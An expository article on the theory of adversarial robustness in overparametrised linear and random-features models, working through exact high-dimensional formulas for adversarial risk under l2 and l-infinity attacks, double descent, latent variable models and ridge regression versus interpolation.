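# Overparametrisation and adversarial test error: what exact high-dimensional analyses show

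## Adversarial test error, model size and the proportional limit

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a small change to an input that makes the model's output as wrong as possible. In the usual example, a neural network mislabels a photograph of a panda after a change too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial test error is a model's error on new inputs that an attacker has altered in this way. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how this error depends on model size, especially on overparametrisation, which means giving a model more adjustable parameters than it has training examples. Successful neural networks are often overparametrised, and without an attacker their test error tends to fall as they grow.

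Published theoretical results differ on whether more parameters help against an attacker, and Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, described "rather conflicting messages". Exact calculations for linear models, and their own for a simple two-layer network, show adversarial test error rising as the number of parameters grows relative to the amount of data. By contrast, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting n noisy examples in d dimensions smoothly, so that small changes in input cannot cause large changes in output, requires on the order of n × d parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates this bound with explicit constants.

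Bubeck and Sellke's theorem constrains models that fit their training data more closely than the noise justifies, whereas the calculations concern error on new data, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Bubeck and Sellke describe how they are related as an open problem. The calculations also cover a narrow range of models. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes existing work on the robustness of overfitted estimators as almost exclusively about high-dimensional linear regression. Restricting the models this way makes it possible to compute exactly how adversarial test error depends on model size, and to see which assumption changes it.

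### Risk with and without an attacker

Take a training set of n pairs (x, y), where the input x has d coordinates and the label y is a number. A linear model predicts x·β, where β is a vector of p fitted parameters, one per coordinate, so that p = d. Its standard risk R is the expected squared error on a fresh pair from the same source:

R = E[(y − x·β)²].

Now let an attacker who knows x, y and β add to x any vector δ of length at most ε. The permitted vectors form the attack ball, and ε is its radius. The adversarial risk is the expected error at the worst point of the ball:

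E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − (x + δ)·β)²].

The length of δ depends on the choice of norm. An ℓ2 attack limits its Euclidean length to ε. An ℓ∞ attack limits the size of each coordinate to ε, so the attacker can shift all d coordinates by ε, giving δ a Euclidean length of ε√d. The same ε therefore allows a larger perturbation under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, and the gap grows with d.

In classification, the label is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of x·β. The robust error, the counterpart of adversarial risk, is the probability that the model assigns the wrong label to at least one point in the ball around x.

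Standard training picks the β that minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training, also called robust empirical risk minimisation, picks the β that minimises the average worst-case loss, as though the attacker had already moved each training input to its worst point for that β. When p exceeds n, standard training can usually interpolate, meaning fit every training example exactly, and infinitely many vectors β do so. Theorists mostly study the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest Euclidean length. One practical reason is that gradient descent on the squared error converges to exactly this vector if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

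### The worst-case loss of a linear model

For a linear model the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Write e = y − x·β for the error before the attack. Moving x to x + δ turns the error into e − δ·β, so the attack matters only through the single number δ·β. Over the attack ball this number takes every value from −ε‖β‖* to ε‖β‖*, where the dual norm ‖β‖* is the largest value of δ·β over vectors δ of length one. The attacker chooses whichever end adds to the existing error:

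max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − (x + δ)·β)² = (|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖*)².

For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of β, and the worst δ points along β or against it. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, because the attacker shifts each coordinate by ε in a direction that depends on the sign of its parameter. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the general case from Hölder's inequality, which bounds δ·β by the product of δ's norm and β's dual norm. The same reasoning applies to linear classifiers, where an attacker can flip the predicted sign when ε‖β‖* exceeds the input's margin, |x·β|.

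Expanding the square and averaging over test points gives R + 2ε‖β‖*·E|e| + ε²‖β‖*². Only the mean absolute error E|e| remains to find. If the inputs and the label noise are Gaussian with mean zero, then e is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance R, and its mean absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times √R. For an ℓ2 attack, with L standing for the squared Euclidean length of β, the adversarial risk is

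R + ε²L + 2√(2/π)·ε·√(RL).

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) state this as a lemma in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, with both risks divided by the number of parameters. It holds however β was trained, so model size affects ℓ2 adversarial risk only through R and L. Gaussian data are convenient but not essential, since Ribeiro and Schön show that, for any distribution, the adversarial risk lies between R + ε²L and twice that amount.

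A small calculation shows the trade-off between R and L. Suppose that inputs have independent coordinates of variance 1, that the true rule is y = x·β₀ plus noise of variance 1, that β₀ has length 1, and that ε = 0.5. A model that has learned β₀ perfectly has R = 1, L = 1 and an adversarial risk of about 2.05. A model that predicts zero for every input has R = 2, L = 0 and a slightly lower adversarial risk of 2.00. A model that uses half of β₀ does better than either, with R = 1.25, L = 0.25 and an adversarial risk of 1.76. Shrinking β₀ helps here because the attack adds more error when the parameter vector is longer, even if that vector is correct.

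For a linear model, √L is also the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem bounds this constant from below. A model can thus become smoother as it grows and still have a higher adversarial risk, if R rises enough to outweigh the fall in L.

### The proportional regime

Both R and L depend on the random training set, so a formula for them needs averaging or a limit. Classical statistics keeps the number of parameters constant and lets n go to infinity, so the fitted vector converges to the best available one and overparametrisation never occurs. In the proportional regime, n, d and p all go to infinity while their ratios stay constant, so a model with two parameters per training example keeps that ratio as it grows. Estimation error does not vanish in this limit, and the risk becomes a function of the ratios, chiefly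 the overparametrisation ratio p/n.

Summaries of the interpolator β, such as R and L, settle to definite values even though β itself changes with every training set. With noiseless labels and p > n, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β₀ onto the n-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, this subspace points in a uniformly random direction, and the projection keeps on average a share n/p of the squared length of β₀. For large n, a single training set is unlikely to give a very different share, because the squared length is a sum of many small contributions whose fluctuations largely cancel. Ribeiro and Schön use a standard bound under which the projected length differs from its typical value by more than a fraction t with probability at most 2exp(−ct²n), for some constant c.

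The bound also suggests why moderate sizes suffice. Deviations of the order of 1/√n are the ones it leaves likely, and at n = 300 that is about 6 per cent, up to a constant. Simulations agree with the limiting formulas at such sizes:

- Hastie and colleagues plot simulated risks for n = 200 beside their theoretical curves.
- In Ribeiro and Schön's experiments with n = 300, the adversarial risk closely follows the predicted bounds.
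- Hassani and Javanmard report an excellent match with d = 100 and n = 300.
- Javanmard and colleagues find a close match for adversarial training with p = 1,000.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracked adversarial risk during training by stochastic gradient descent, and the simulated risk curves concentrated around a deterministic curve as d increased. The proven guarantees are weaker. Ribeiro and Schön report that Hastie and colleagues, under weaker assumptions than Ribeiro and Schön's, obtain a convergence rate of n^(−1/7), which is still 0.47 at n = 200. The case for trusting the limit for models of ordinary size therefore depends a good deal on simulation.

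The proportional limit also requires a choice of how the attack's strength scales with the dimension d. An input with d independent coordinates of variance one has length close to √d, so an ℓ2 attack of constant radius becomes tiny relative to the input as d grows, though it can still be harmful. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use the same proportion, with inputs of length about one and an ℓ2 radius that shrinks like 1/√d. In their classification problem, a radius that shrinks faster has no effect in the limit, and one that shrinks more slowly flips every label. Javanmard and colleagues observe that regression has no such abrupt change, because the squared error grows smoothly with the attack's strength.

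### Double descent without an attacker

Double descent is a pattern in which test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and then falls again as the model grows further. Researchers observed it in neural networks and random forests, and Hastie and colleagues showed that plain least squares is enough to produce it. Let the inputs have independent coordinates of variance one, let the true vector β₀ have squared length r², and let the label noise have variance σ². In the proportional limit the standard risk of the least-squares fit, or of the minimum-norm interpolator once p exceeds n, is

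R = σ² + σ²·p/(n − p) for p < n,

R = σ² + r²(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n) for p > n.

Hastie and colleagues' definition of risk excludes the leading σ², the noise in the test label. Below the threshold, all the avoidable error is variance, the effect of noise in the training labels. Above it, there is also a bias term, r²(1 − n/p), because the training inputs no longer span the whole space and the fit misses the part of β₀ outside their span.

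With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the risk is 2 when p/n, the ratio of parameters to examples, is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. The risk is infinite at the threshold, p/n = 1. It falls to 11.5 at p/n = 1.1 and reaches a second low of about 4.5 near p/n = 1.8, then climbs slowly towards 6, the risk of always predicting zero. The second descent occurs because variance falls. With more features, the interpolator can fit the same labels with a shorter coefficient vector, so label noise affects it less.

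In this example the lowest risk lies below the threshold, so an overparametrised model is never the best choice. When the inputs are instead many noisy measurements of a few underlying variables, Hastie and colleagues find that for natural parameter choices the risk falls throughout the overparametrised range. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ times the squared length of β, and in the first example a well-chosen λ beats the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio p/n. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes double descent as a result of under-regularisation, not an intrinsic statistical phenomenon. These results complicate any claim that size hurts robustness. Hassani and Javanmard caution that linear models do best when underparametrised even without an attacker, so a rising adversarial risk in such a model may have little to do with the attack.

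### Three proof tools

Random matrix theory describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. It applies when β has an explicit formula in terms of the data, as it does for least squares and ridge regression. In the example above, the variance is σ²/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, where X is the n × p matrix of training inputs. Each eigenvalue is random, but their histogram converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a curve whose shape depends only on p/n. The variance therefore converges too. At p = n the curve extends down to zero and the reciprocals grow without bound, which accounts for the peak in double descent. It is enough for the entries of X to be independent, with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments, so they need not be Gaussian.

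Adversarial training has no explicit solution, because its loss contains the product of |y − x·β| and ‖β‖. Here the main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT). Javanmard and colleagues first replace the attacker's maximum by its closed form. They then introduce an auxiliary vector u and rewrite training as a problem in which the data matrix appears only once, in the form

min over β, max over u, of uᵀXβ + φ(β, u),

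where φ is convex in β and concave in u. The CGMT permits an exchange of the term uᵀXβ for ‖β‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀβ, where g and h are independent vectors of standard Gaussian entries, without changing the limiting behaviour of the solution. An n × p array of random numbers thereby gives way to n + p of them. In the limit these enter only through a few averages, and what is left is an optimisation over five ordinary numbers, which a computer solves quickly. Its solution gives the limiting estimation error and the limiting length of β, hence R and L.

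The CGMT requires Gaussian data, and the outputs of a neural network's hidden layer are not Gaussian. Gaussian equivalence makes the theorem applicable to random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Hassani and Javanmard split the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies, into a constant, a linear part and a remainder uncorrelated with both, and replace the remainder with independent Gaussian noise. For a ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, shifted to have mean zero, a hidden unit with weight vector w behaves like 0.5·(w·x) plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The substitution works because a prediction is a weighted sum of many weakly correlated hidden-unit outputs, and such a sum is nearly Gaussian by a central limit theorem.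 The earlier proof that Hassani and Javanmard adapted required a smooth, odd activation function and had no attack term, so they had to establish the equivalence anew for adversarial training. Their result does not cover networks that learn their first layer, and Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could change an interpolator's behaviour significantly.

### Three meanings of a larger model

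In the literature, a "larger" model can mean three things. In plain linear regression, it means more input dimensions. Each added parameter comes with a new input coordinate, so the learning problem changes along with the model, and the attacker gains another direction to perturb. Raising p/n also leaves fewer examples per input dimension, and no experiment within the model can separate the effect of having more parameters from the effect of having fewer examples per dimension.

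Hassani and Javanmard chose random features so that they could vary model size without changing the input dimension. The model grows by adding hidden units, while the inputs keep their d coordinates and the true rule stays the same. The attacker still moves x in d dimensions, however many hidden units the network has.

In the remaining sense, a larger model has more measurements of the same hidden causes. In a latent variable model, the label depends on d hidden variables z, and the learner sees only p features x = Wz + u, where W is a matrix of weights and u is noise. Each added feature provides new information about z, so adding features helps ordinary prediction, unlike adding coordinates in the plain linear model. Vilucchio and colleagues use "overparametrised" differently for latent variable models, to mean that p exceeds d, whatever the number of training examples.

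Under Gaussian equivalence, the hidden layer of a random features model behaves like a linear map of the input x plus noise, which makes it a latent variable model with x in the role of z. Without an attacker, the two models give the same kind of test error curve. With an attacker, the result depends on which variables can be altered. Ribeiro and Schön let the attacker alter the p observed features, so the number of dimensions open to attack grows with the model. Vilucchio and colleagues focus on attacks on the d latent variables, while Hassani and Javanmard study attacks on the inputs. In both cases, the number of dimensions open to attack stays fixed as the model grows.

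## Minimum-norm linear regression attacked at test time

In the simplest case, training takes no account of the attacker. Ribeiro and Schön fit a linear model to unaltered training data, using the minimum-norm interpolator once p exceeds n, and let the attacker alter only the test inputs. Against an ℓ2 attack, the adversarial risk depends on the standard risk R and the squared length L of the fitted vector. The limit of R is the double descent curve given earlier, for inputs with independent coordinates of variance one, a true vector β₀ of squared length r² and label noise of variance σ². For the same data, Hastie and colleagues also found the limit of L:

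L = r² + σ²·p/(n − p) for p < n,

L = r²·n/p + σ²·n/(p − n) for p > n.

Below the threshold, the fitted vector is longer than β₀ because it is β₀ plus a contribution from the noise. Like R, L grows without bound as p approaches n. Above the threshold, L falls steadily. Once p is much larger than n, L is close to (r² + σ²)·n/p, so the length √L shrinks like √(n/p).

A training set with a single example shows why the minimum-norm solution gets shorter as p grows. Let each of the p coordinates of the input x be +1 or −1, and let the label be y. The shortest vector β with x·β = y has entries y·xⱼ/p. Doubling p halves every entry and doubles their number, so the squared length, y²/p, halves. With n examples, the term r²·n/p comes from the projection of β₀ onto the span of the training inputs. The other term comes from fitting the noise, and it also falls as p grows because the fit can spread over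 more coordinates. Ribeiro and Schön prove a matching bound for finite n and p, assuming that the inputs have light tails and that rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged.

### Falling adversarial risk and the zero predictor

Let signal and noise both have variance 1, so that r² = σ² = 1, and let the attack have radius ε = 2. The formula for Gaussian data then gives these limits:

| p/n | Standard risk R | Squared length L | Adversarial risk |
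|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 0.21 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.7 |

The standard risk is almost the same in the first and last rows, but L falls by a factor of about 100, which lowers the adversarial risk. Ribeiro and Schön conclude from curves of this kind that adding parameters can make the minimum-norm solution more robust to ℓ2 attacks, and that an overparametrised model can have a lower adversarial risk than an underparametrised one.

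The table's arithmetic is right, but it lacks a baseline. A model that always predicts zero has an adversarial risk of r² + σ² = 2 at any attack radius, because its prediction doesn't depend on the input. Every model in the table has a higher risk. The interpolator gets close to 2 at p/n = 100 only because its parameter vector is almost zero. A model with parameters exactly equal to β₀ would have a risk of 8.2, well above that of the interpolator at p/n = 10, which has learned very little about β₀.

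It is possible to work out when an attack is this strong. Start from β = 0 and take a short step of length c towards β₀. The standard risk falls by about 2rc, while the attack adds about 2√(2/π)·ε·c·√(r² + σ²). The attack's contribution is the larger one when

ε > √(π/2)·r/√(r² + σ²).

Ribeiro and Schön prove that the adversarial risk is convex in β, so if no small step away from β = 0 lowers it, no larger step does either. The zero predictor is therefore the best linear model above the critical radius. This radius is 0.89 for r² = σ² = 1 and 1.02 for their example, where r² = 2 and σ² = 1. Their remark that the adversarial risk falls with model size refers to ε = 2, which is above the critical radius. At p/n = 10 in that example, the interpolator's adversarial risk is 7.2, compared with 3 for the zero predictor.

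Under weaker attacks the model can be useful, but making it larger no longer helps. An example needs more signal than noise, because Hastie and colleagues show that when the two are equal, the interpolator never beats the zero predictor, even without an attacker. With signal strength r² = 5, noise variance σ² = 1 and attack strength ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk is 2.6 at p/n = 0.5, 5.2 at p/n = 2, 5.9 at 10 and 6.06 at 100, compared with 6 for the zero predictor. The adversarial risk therefore rises with size over most of the overparametrised range, much as the standard risk does.

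When p/n is large, the standard risk differs from r² + σ² by an amount of order n/p, while the attack adds about 1.6·ε·(r² + σ²)·√(n/p), which shrinks more slowly. At any attack radius ε > 0, a sufficiently large interpolator therefore has a higher adversarial risk than the zero predictor, and approaches the zero predictor's risk from above as p/n grows. In the example with ε = 0.1, the interpolator does worse than the zero predictor from about p/n = 17 onwards. The isotropic model, in which all input directions have equal variance, thus does not support the idea that a larger model is both useful and more robust.

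### A latent variable model in which size helps

Because the isotropic model predicts best when it is small, Ribeiro and Schön added a second data source in which larger models predict better. It is a latent variable model with d hidden variables z, features x = Wz + u and labels y = z·θ plus noise. The columns of W are orthogonal and have squared length p/d, which keeps the ratio of signal to noise in x constant as features are added. In their experiment d = 20, n = 200, the label noise has variance 0.1 and ε = 0.1. They scaled the inputs in two ways, one of which divides x by √p so that its typical Euclidean length does not depend on p.

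With that scaling and a vector θ of length 1, the general theorem of Hastie and colleagues for correlated inputs gives the following limits for ℓ2 attacks:

| p/n | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Under attack, the zero predictor scores 1.1 here, and the best model below the interpolation threshold scores about 1.03. The larger models have lower error than both. Ribeiro and Schön's simulations show the same fall in ℓ2 adversarial risk throughout the overparametrised range, under both scalings.

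The standard risk falls to near its floor of 0.1, so shrinkage towards a useless predictor cannot explain this result. A weighted average of many noisy measurements of the same 20 variables, z, recovers them well because the noise averages out. Hastie and colleagues describe the limit as ridge regression on z itself. In this model, unlike the isotropic one, ℓ2 robustness and accuracy improve together because the new parameters come with new information about the label.

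### ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ1 length

The relevant norm for an ℓ∞ attack is the ℓ1 norm, ‖β‖₁. In the example with one training input, the p entries of β each have size |y|/p, so ‖β‖₁ = |y| for every p. Spreading the fit over more coordinates therefore reduces the Euclidean norm of β without changing its ℓ1 norm. With n examples, the interpolator's entries have a typical size of order √n/p, so its squared Euclidean norm is of order n/p and shrinks as p grows, while its ℓ1 norm stays of order √n.

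As p grows, an ℓ∞ attacker therefore gains new coordinates to perturb exactly as fast as the old ones lose influence. With n = 100, r² = σ² = 1, a β₀ in a random direction and ε = 0.1 in each coordinate, the adversarial risk is about 7.9 at p/n = 2 and 6.0 at p/n = 10. It then levels off at 5.8, nearly three times the zero predictor's risk of 2. Under an ℓ2 attack of any constant radius, it would fall to 2.

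Ribeiro and Schön stated the claim about the ℓ1 length as a conjecture and supported it with simulations. Let Φβ₀ be the projection of β₀ onto a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space. The conjecture is that the mean of ‖Φβ₀‖₁ equals c·√n times the Euclidean length of β₀, with c about 0.8 in their experiments. They proved that ‖Φβ₀‖₁ is rarely far from its mean, so only the value of the mean remained unproven.

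An older theorem gives the order of magnitude of the interpolator's ℓ1 length. The interpolator lies in the span of the n training inputs, which is a random subspace when the inputs are Gaussian. Kashin proved that when the dimension of a random subspace is a constant fraction of p, every vector in it has an ℓ1 length of at least a constant times √p times its Euclidean length. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) derives this result with random matrices. The ℓ1 length of any vector is also at most √p times its Euclidean length. A Euclidean length of order √(n/p) therefore implies an ℓ1 length of order √n, whatever the labels are.

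The constant c can be derived by splitting Φβ₀ into a part along β₀ and a part perpendicular to it. The first is close to (n/p)·β₀. For p much larger than n, the second has length close to r√(n/p), and because the subspace has no preferred direction, it points in a uniformly random direction perpendicular to β₀. In high dimension its entries are nearly Gaussian, and a mean-zero Gaussian variable has a mean absolute value of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations. The ℓ1 norm of the second part is therefore about 0.80·√p·r√(n/p) = 0.80·r√n. The part along β₀ can change this by at most r√n·√(n/p), which is negligible when p is much larger than n. So c is √(2/π), which matches the measured value.

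The conjectured equality, however, does not hold exactly for every β₀ and every p. At p = n the projection leaves β₀ unchanged, and its ℓ1 norm can be anything from r, if β₀ has a single nonzero entry, to r√n, if all its entries have the same size. The conjecture holds in the limit of large p/n, or at any p/n if β₀ points in a random direction.

Two later results include label noise. *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) proves that the ℓ1 norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is of order √n·√(r² + σ²) for Gaussian inputs, p a constant multiple of n, and a β₀ with enough zero entries. *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that, for isotropic Gaussian inputs, the interpolator behaves like β₀ with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate, all multiplied by n/p. The theorem covers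 any function of the vector that changes by no more than the vector does. Applied to one such function, ‖β‖₁/√p, it gives an ℓ1 norm of about 0.80·√(n(r² + σ²)) when p is much larger than n.

### Weak features

The sharpest contrast between standard and adversarial risk comes from an example that Ribeiro and Schön adapted from a classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is Gaussian with variance 1, and each of the p features is (y + uⱼ)/√p, with independent Gaussian noise uⱼ of variance 1. A single feature accounts for half of the variance of y, and many features together determine y almost completely. The predictor whose parameters all equal 1/√p outputs y plus the average of the noise terms, so its standard risk is 1/p, which goes to 0 as features are added.

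An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts all p features by ε in the same direction moves the prediction by ε·p/√p = ε√p. The exact adversarial risk is

1/p + ε²p + 2√(2/π)·ε.

For ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk is about 1.2 with 100 features and about 100 with 10,000, while the zero predictor has a risk of 1. As the standard risk goes to zero, the adversarial risk grows in proportion to p. Under an ℓ2 attack, the same predictor's adversarial risk goes to ε² instead, because its Euclidean length is 1 for every p. Ribeiro and Schön also replaced the fixed predictor with a minimum-norm solution fitted to training data and saw the same pattern.

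The divergence depends as much on the choice of attack as on the predictor. The contribution of y to each feature is typically about 1/√p, or 0.01 when p = 10,000. A shift of 0.1 is ten times that and about seven times the feature's standard deviation, so an attacker with this budget can make every feature look as if it came from a very different label. If ε shrank in proportion to 1/√p, as the features do, the shift in the prediction would stay constant and there would be no divergence.

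### Scaling the inputs

The weak features include a factor of 1/√p that the isotropic inputs lack. Dividing all inputs by √p multiplies the fitted vector by √p, so the predictions and the standard risk stay the same. The adversarial risk changes if the attack radius ε stays fixed, because ε is then larger relative to the input. Ribeiro and Schön show that dividing the inputs by √p is equivalent to keeping the original inputs and multiplying ε by √p.

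After the division, the squared length of the isotropic interpolator is

pL = r²·n + σ²·np/(p − n),

which no longer goes to zero as p grows but settles at n(r² + σ²). The ℓ2 benefit of size disappears with it. For n = 100, r² = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1 on the scaled inputs, the adversarial risk is 5.3 at p/n = 0.5, 9.9 at 2, 7.4 at 10 and 7.2 at 100, and it stays near 7.2 from there on. More training data makes matters worse, as Ribeiro and Schön observe: with p = 1,000, going from 100 to 200 examples raises the adversarial risk from 7.4 to 11.4. The additional examples bring the fit closer to a true vector that is itself long in these units, and they add more noise to fit.

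The table below lists the possible combinations for isotropic inputs in their original units, with n fixed as p grows. The last column describes ε times the dual norm, which is the most the attack can change a prediction.

| Attack | Radius ε | Largest change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | constant | shrinks like √(n/p) |
| ℓ2 | proportional to √p | levels off |
| ℓ∞ | constant | levels off |
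| ℓ∞ | proportional to √(log p) | grows like √(log p) |
| ℓ∞ | proportional to √p | grows like √p |

Larger models become more robust only in the first combination and rapidly lose robustness only in the last. Ribeiro and Schön's first figure uses the latent variable model with its inputs divided by √p. It shows ℓ2 adversarial risk falling as the model grows, while ℓ∞ adversarial risk rises.

Fitted noise can also make a model fragile to ℓ2 attacks when the inputs vary much less in some directions than in others. As a rough rule, the noise part of L is σ²n divided by the total variance of the input directions that absorb the noise. That total is p for isotropic inputs, which gives the earlier σ²n/p, and 1 if those inputs are divided by √p. Ribeiro and Schön study a version of the isotropic model in which every pair of features has correlation ρ. Almost all directions then have variance 1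 − ρ, so the noise part of L rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ).

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and its predictions still converge to the best possible ones. They prove that, as n grows, the excess standard risk goes to zero while the ℓ2 adversarial risk goes to infinity, even though the true vector has bounded length. Benign overfitting requires a very large number of low-variance directions in which the model can store the noise without affecting its predictions on ordinary inputs. Fitting noise through these directions takes large coefficients, and an attacker can move the input along them. Without label noise, the adversarial risk does not diverge, because the interpolator is then a projection of the true vector and cannot be longer than it. *Adversarial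 Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves a similar divergence for minimum-norm interpolation with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks, with the input dimension held constant.

This outcome does not occur in the latent variable model because, as p grows, n stays at 200 and the noise left when predicting the label from the features shrinks. Hao and Zhang let n go to infinity, so the amount of fitted noise keeps growing. The two results do not conflict because they concern different limits.

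### What a fair comparison would hold constant

According to Ribeiro and Schön, the most extreme results usually come from ℓ∞ attacks whose radius is proportional to the Euclidean length of the input. They find this mismatch of norms, often implicit, in influential examples of adversarial vulnerability. The obvious remedy is to measure attack and input in the same norm and set the attack radius ε to a constant share of the input's typical size in that norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 per cent of the mean input norm as its reference. For isotropic inputs, a constant share means a radius proportional to √p for ℓ2 attacks and to √(log p) for ℓ∞ attacks. The difference between the two norms then nearly vanishes, because the effect of an ℓ2 attack levels off and that of an ℓ∞ attack grows very slowly.

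Making ε a constant share of the input's length is still not a neutral choice, because it doesn't account for how the attack changes the correct answer. In the isotropic model, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change the true output x·β₀ by up to εr, whatever the value of p. A constant ε therefore keeps this maximum change fixed, while the perturbation becomes tiny relative to the input as p grows. Letting ε grow like √p keeps the relative size fixed, but the attacker can then change the true output by more and more. In the example with ε = 2, the attacker can move the true output by two of its standard deviations, which is why ignoring the input is the best policy there.

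In the latent variable model, the two criteria agree. With inputs divided by √p, an ℓ2 attack of constant radius is a constant share of the input. For large p, it can change the best linear prediction by about ε√d, which is 0.45 in Ribeiro and Schön's experiment and doesn't depend on the number of features. Their finding that ℓ2 adversarial risk falls with size in this model is therefore better evidence than the steeper fall in the isotropic model. For ℓ∞ attacks on the latent variable model, adversarial risk in their simulations stays roughly constant when the radius matches the largest coordinate, and grows linearly with p when it is mismatched.

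A comparison across model sizes also needs the test errors of the zero predictor and the true rule under the same attack. Without the zero predictor's error, readers could mistake a model that has learned almost nothing for a robust one. They also need the true rule's error to tell whether the attack exploits a weakness in the fitted model or a difficulty in the task itself.

In plain linear regression, changing the number of features p also changes the inputs, which Ribeiro and colleagues call a pitfall of studying minimum-norm solutions. They point to a design by Bach that avoids this by keeping the input x the same and varying only the number p of random projections of x that the learner sees. The attacker then perturbs x itself, and the dual norm applies to the parameters mapped back to the original input coordinates.

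## Ridge regression without noise: fitting the data exactly versus stopping short

The minimum-norm interpolators discussed so far are large models that also fit their training data exactly, so either property could cause a high adversarial risk. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) separated the two for linear models by keeping the number of parameters constant and varying how closely the model fit the data. They also removed the label noise, so that an exact fit would have no errors to memorise. The exact fit still had a higher adversarial risk than a looser one.

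This result is an instance of robust overfitting, in which adversarial test error rises as training approaches a perfect fit. Adversarially trained deep networks often show this behaviour, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is stronger at larger attack radii. Earlier explanations relied mainly on label noise or the shape of the networks' decision boundaries.

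### Attacks that leave the true output unchanged

The inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates of variance one, the true vector β₀ has length 1, and the labels are exactly y = x·β₀. Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus λ‖β‖². As λ goes to zero, its solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, while a positive λ leaves some training error. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect.

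The attacker may add any δ of Euclidean length at most ε that is orthogonal to β₀. Such a perturbation never changes the true output, so the attack exploits only mistakes in the fit, and the true rule has an adversarial risk of zero. The zero predictor has an adversarial risk of 1, the variance of the labels.

Donhauser and colleagues split the fitted vector into a component along β₀ and a remainder perpendicular to it. Let a be the distance between the first component and β₀, called the parallel error, and let b be the length of the remainder, called the orthogonal error. The standard risk is a² + b². Because δ has no component along β₀, the attack can move a prediction by at most εb, and the adversarial risk is

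a² + (1 + ε²)b² + 2√(2/π)·ε·b·√(a² + b²).

Both terms that contain ε also contain b, so under attack the orthogonal error costs more than a parallel error of the same size.

Even without label noise, the interpolator has an orthogonal error, because projecting β₀ onto the span of the training inputs changes its direction. At p/n = 2, the interpolator is half of β₀ plus a perpendicular part of length 0.5, so a² and b² are both 0.25.

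A small penalty λ then raises a² by about λ/2 and lowers b² by about λ/2. The standard risk hardly changes, because λ = 0 minimises it. The adversarial risk falls, because it gives b more weight than the standard risk does. Donhauser and colleagues attribute the benefit to this difference in weights, for sufficiently strong attacks. Their limiting formulas imply that some positive penalty beats interpolation at every attack radius ε > 0 and every p/n > 1, because the gain is proportional to λ and the loss only to λ².

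### How much the penalty helps

With p/n = 2 and ε = 0.4, the formulas give these limits:

| Model | a² | b² | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |

A penalty of 0.2 is close to the best choice here, and it lowers the adversarial risk by less than 3 per cent. With ε = 0.1, the best penalty lowers the risk by less than 0.2 per cent. So in this model, fitting noiseless data exactly provably increases the adversarial risk, but only slightly.

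The harm grows with the overparametrisation ratio. The next table keeps ε at 0.4 and uses the best penalty for each p/n:

| p/n | Interpolator, standard risk | Interpolator, adversarial risk | Best ridge, adversarial risk | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.948 | 0.901 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.054 | 0.979 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.096 | 1.000 | infinite |

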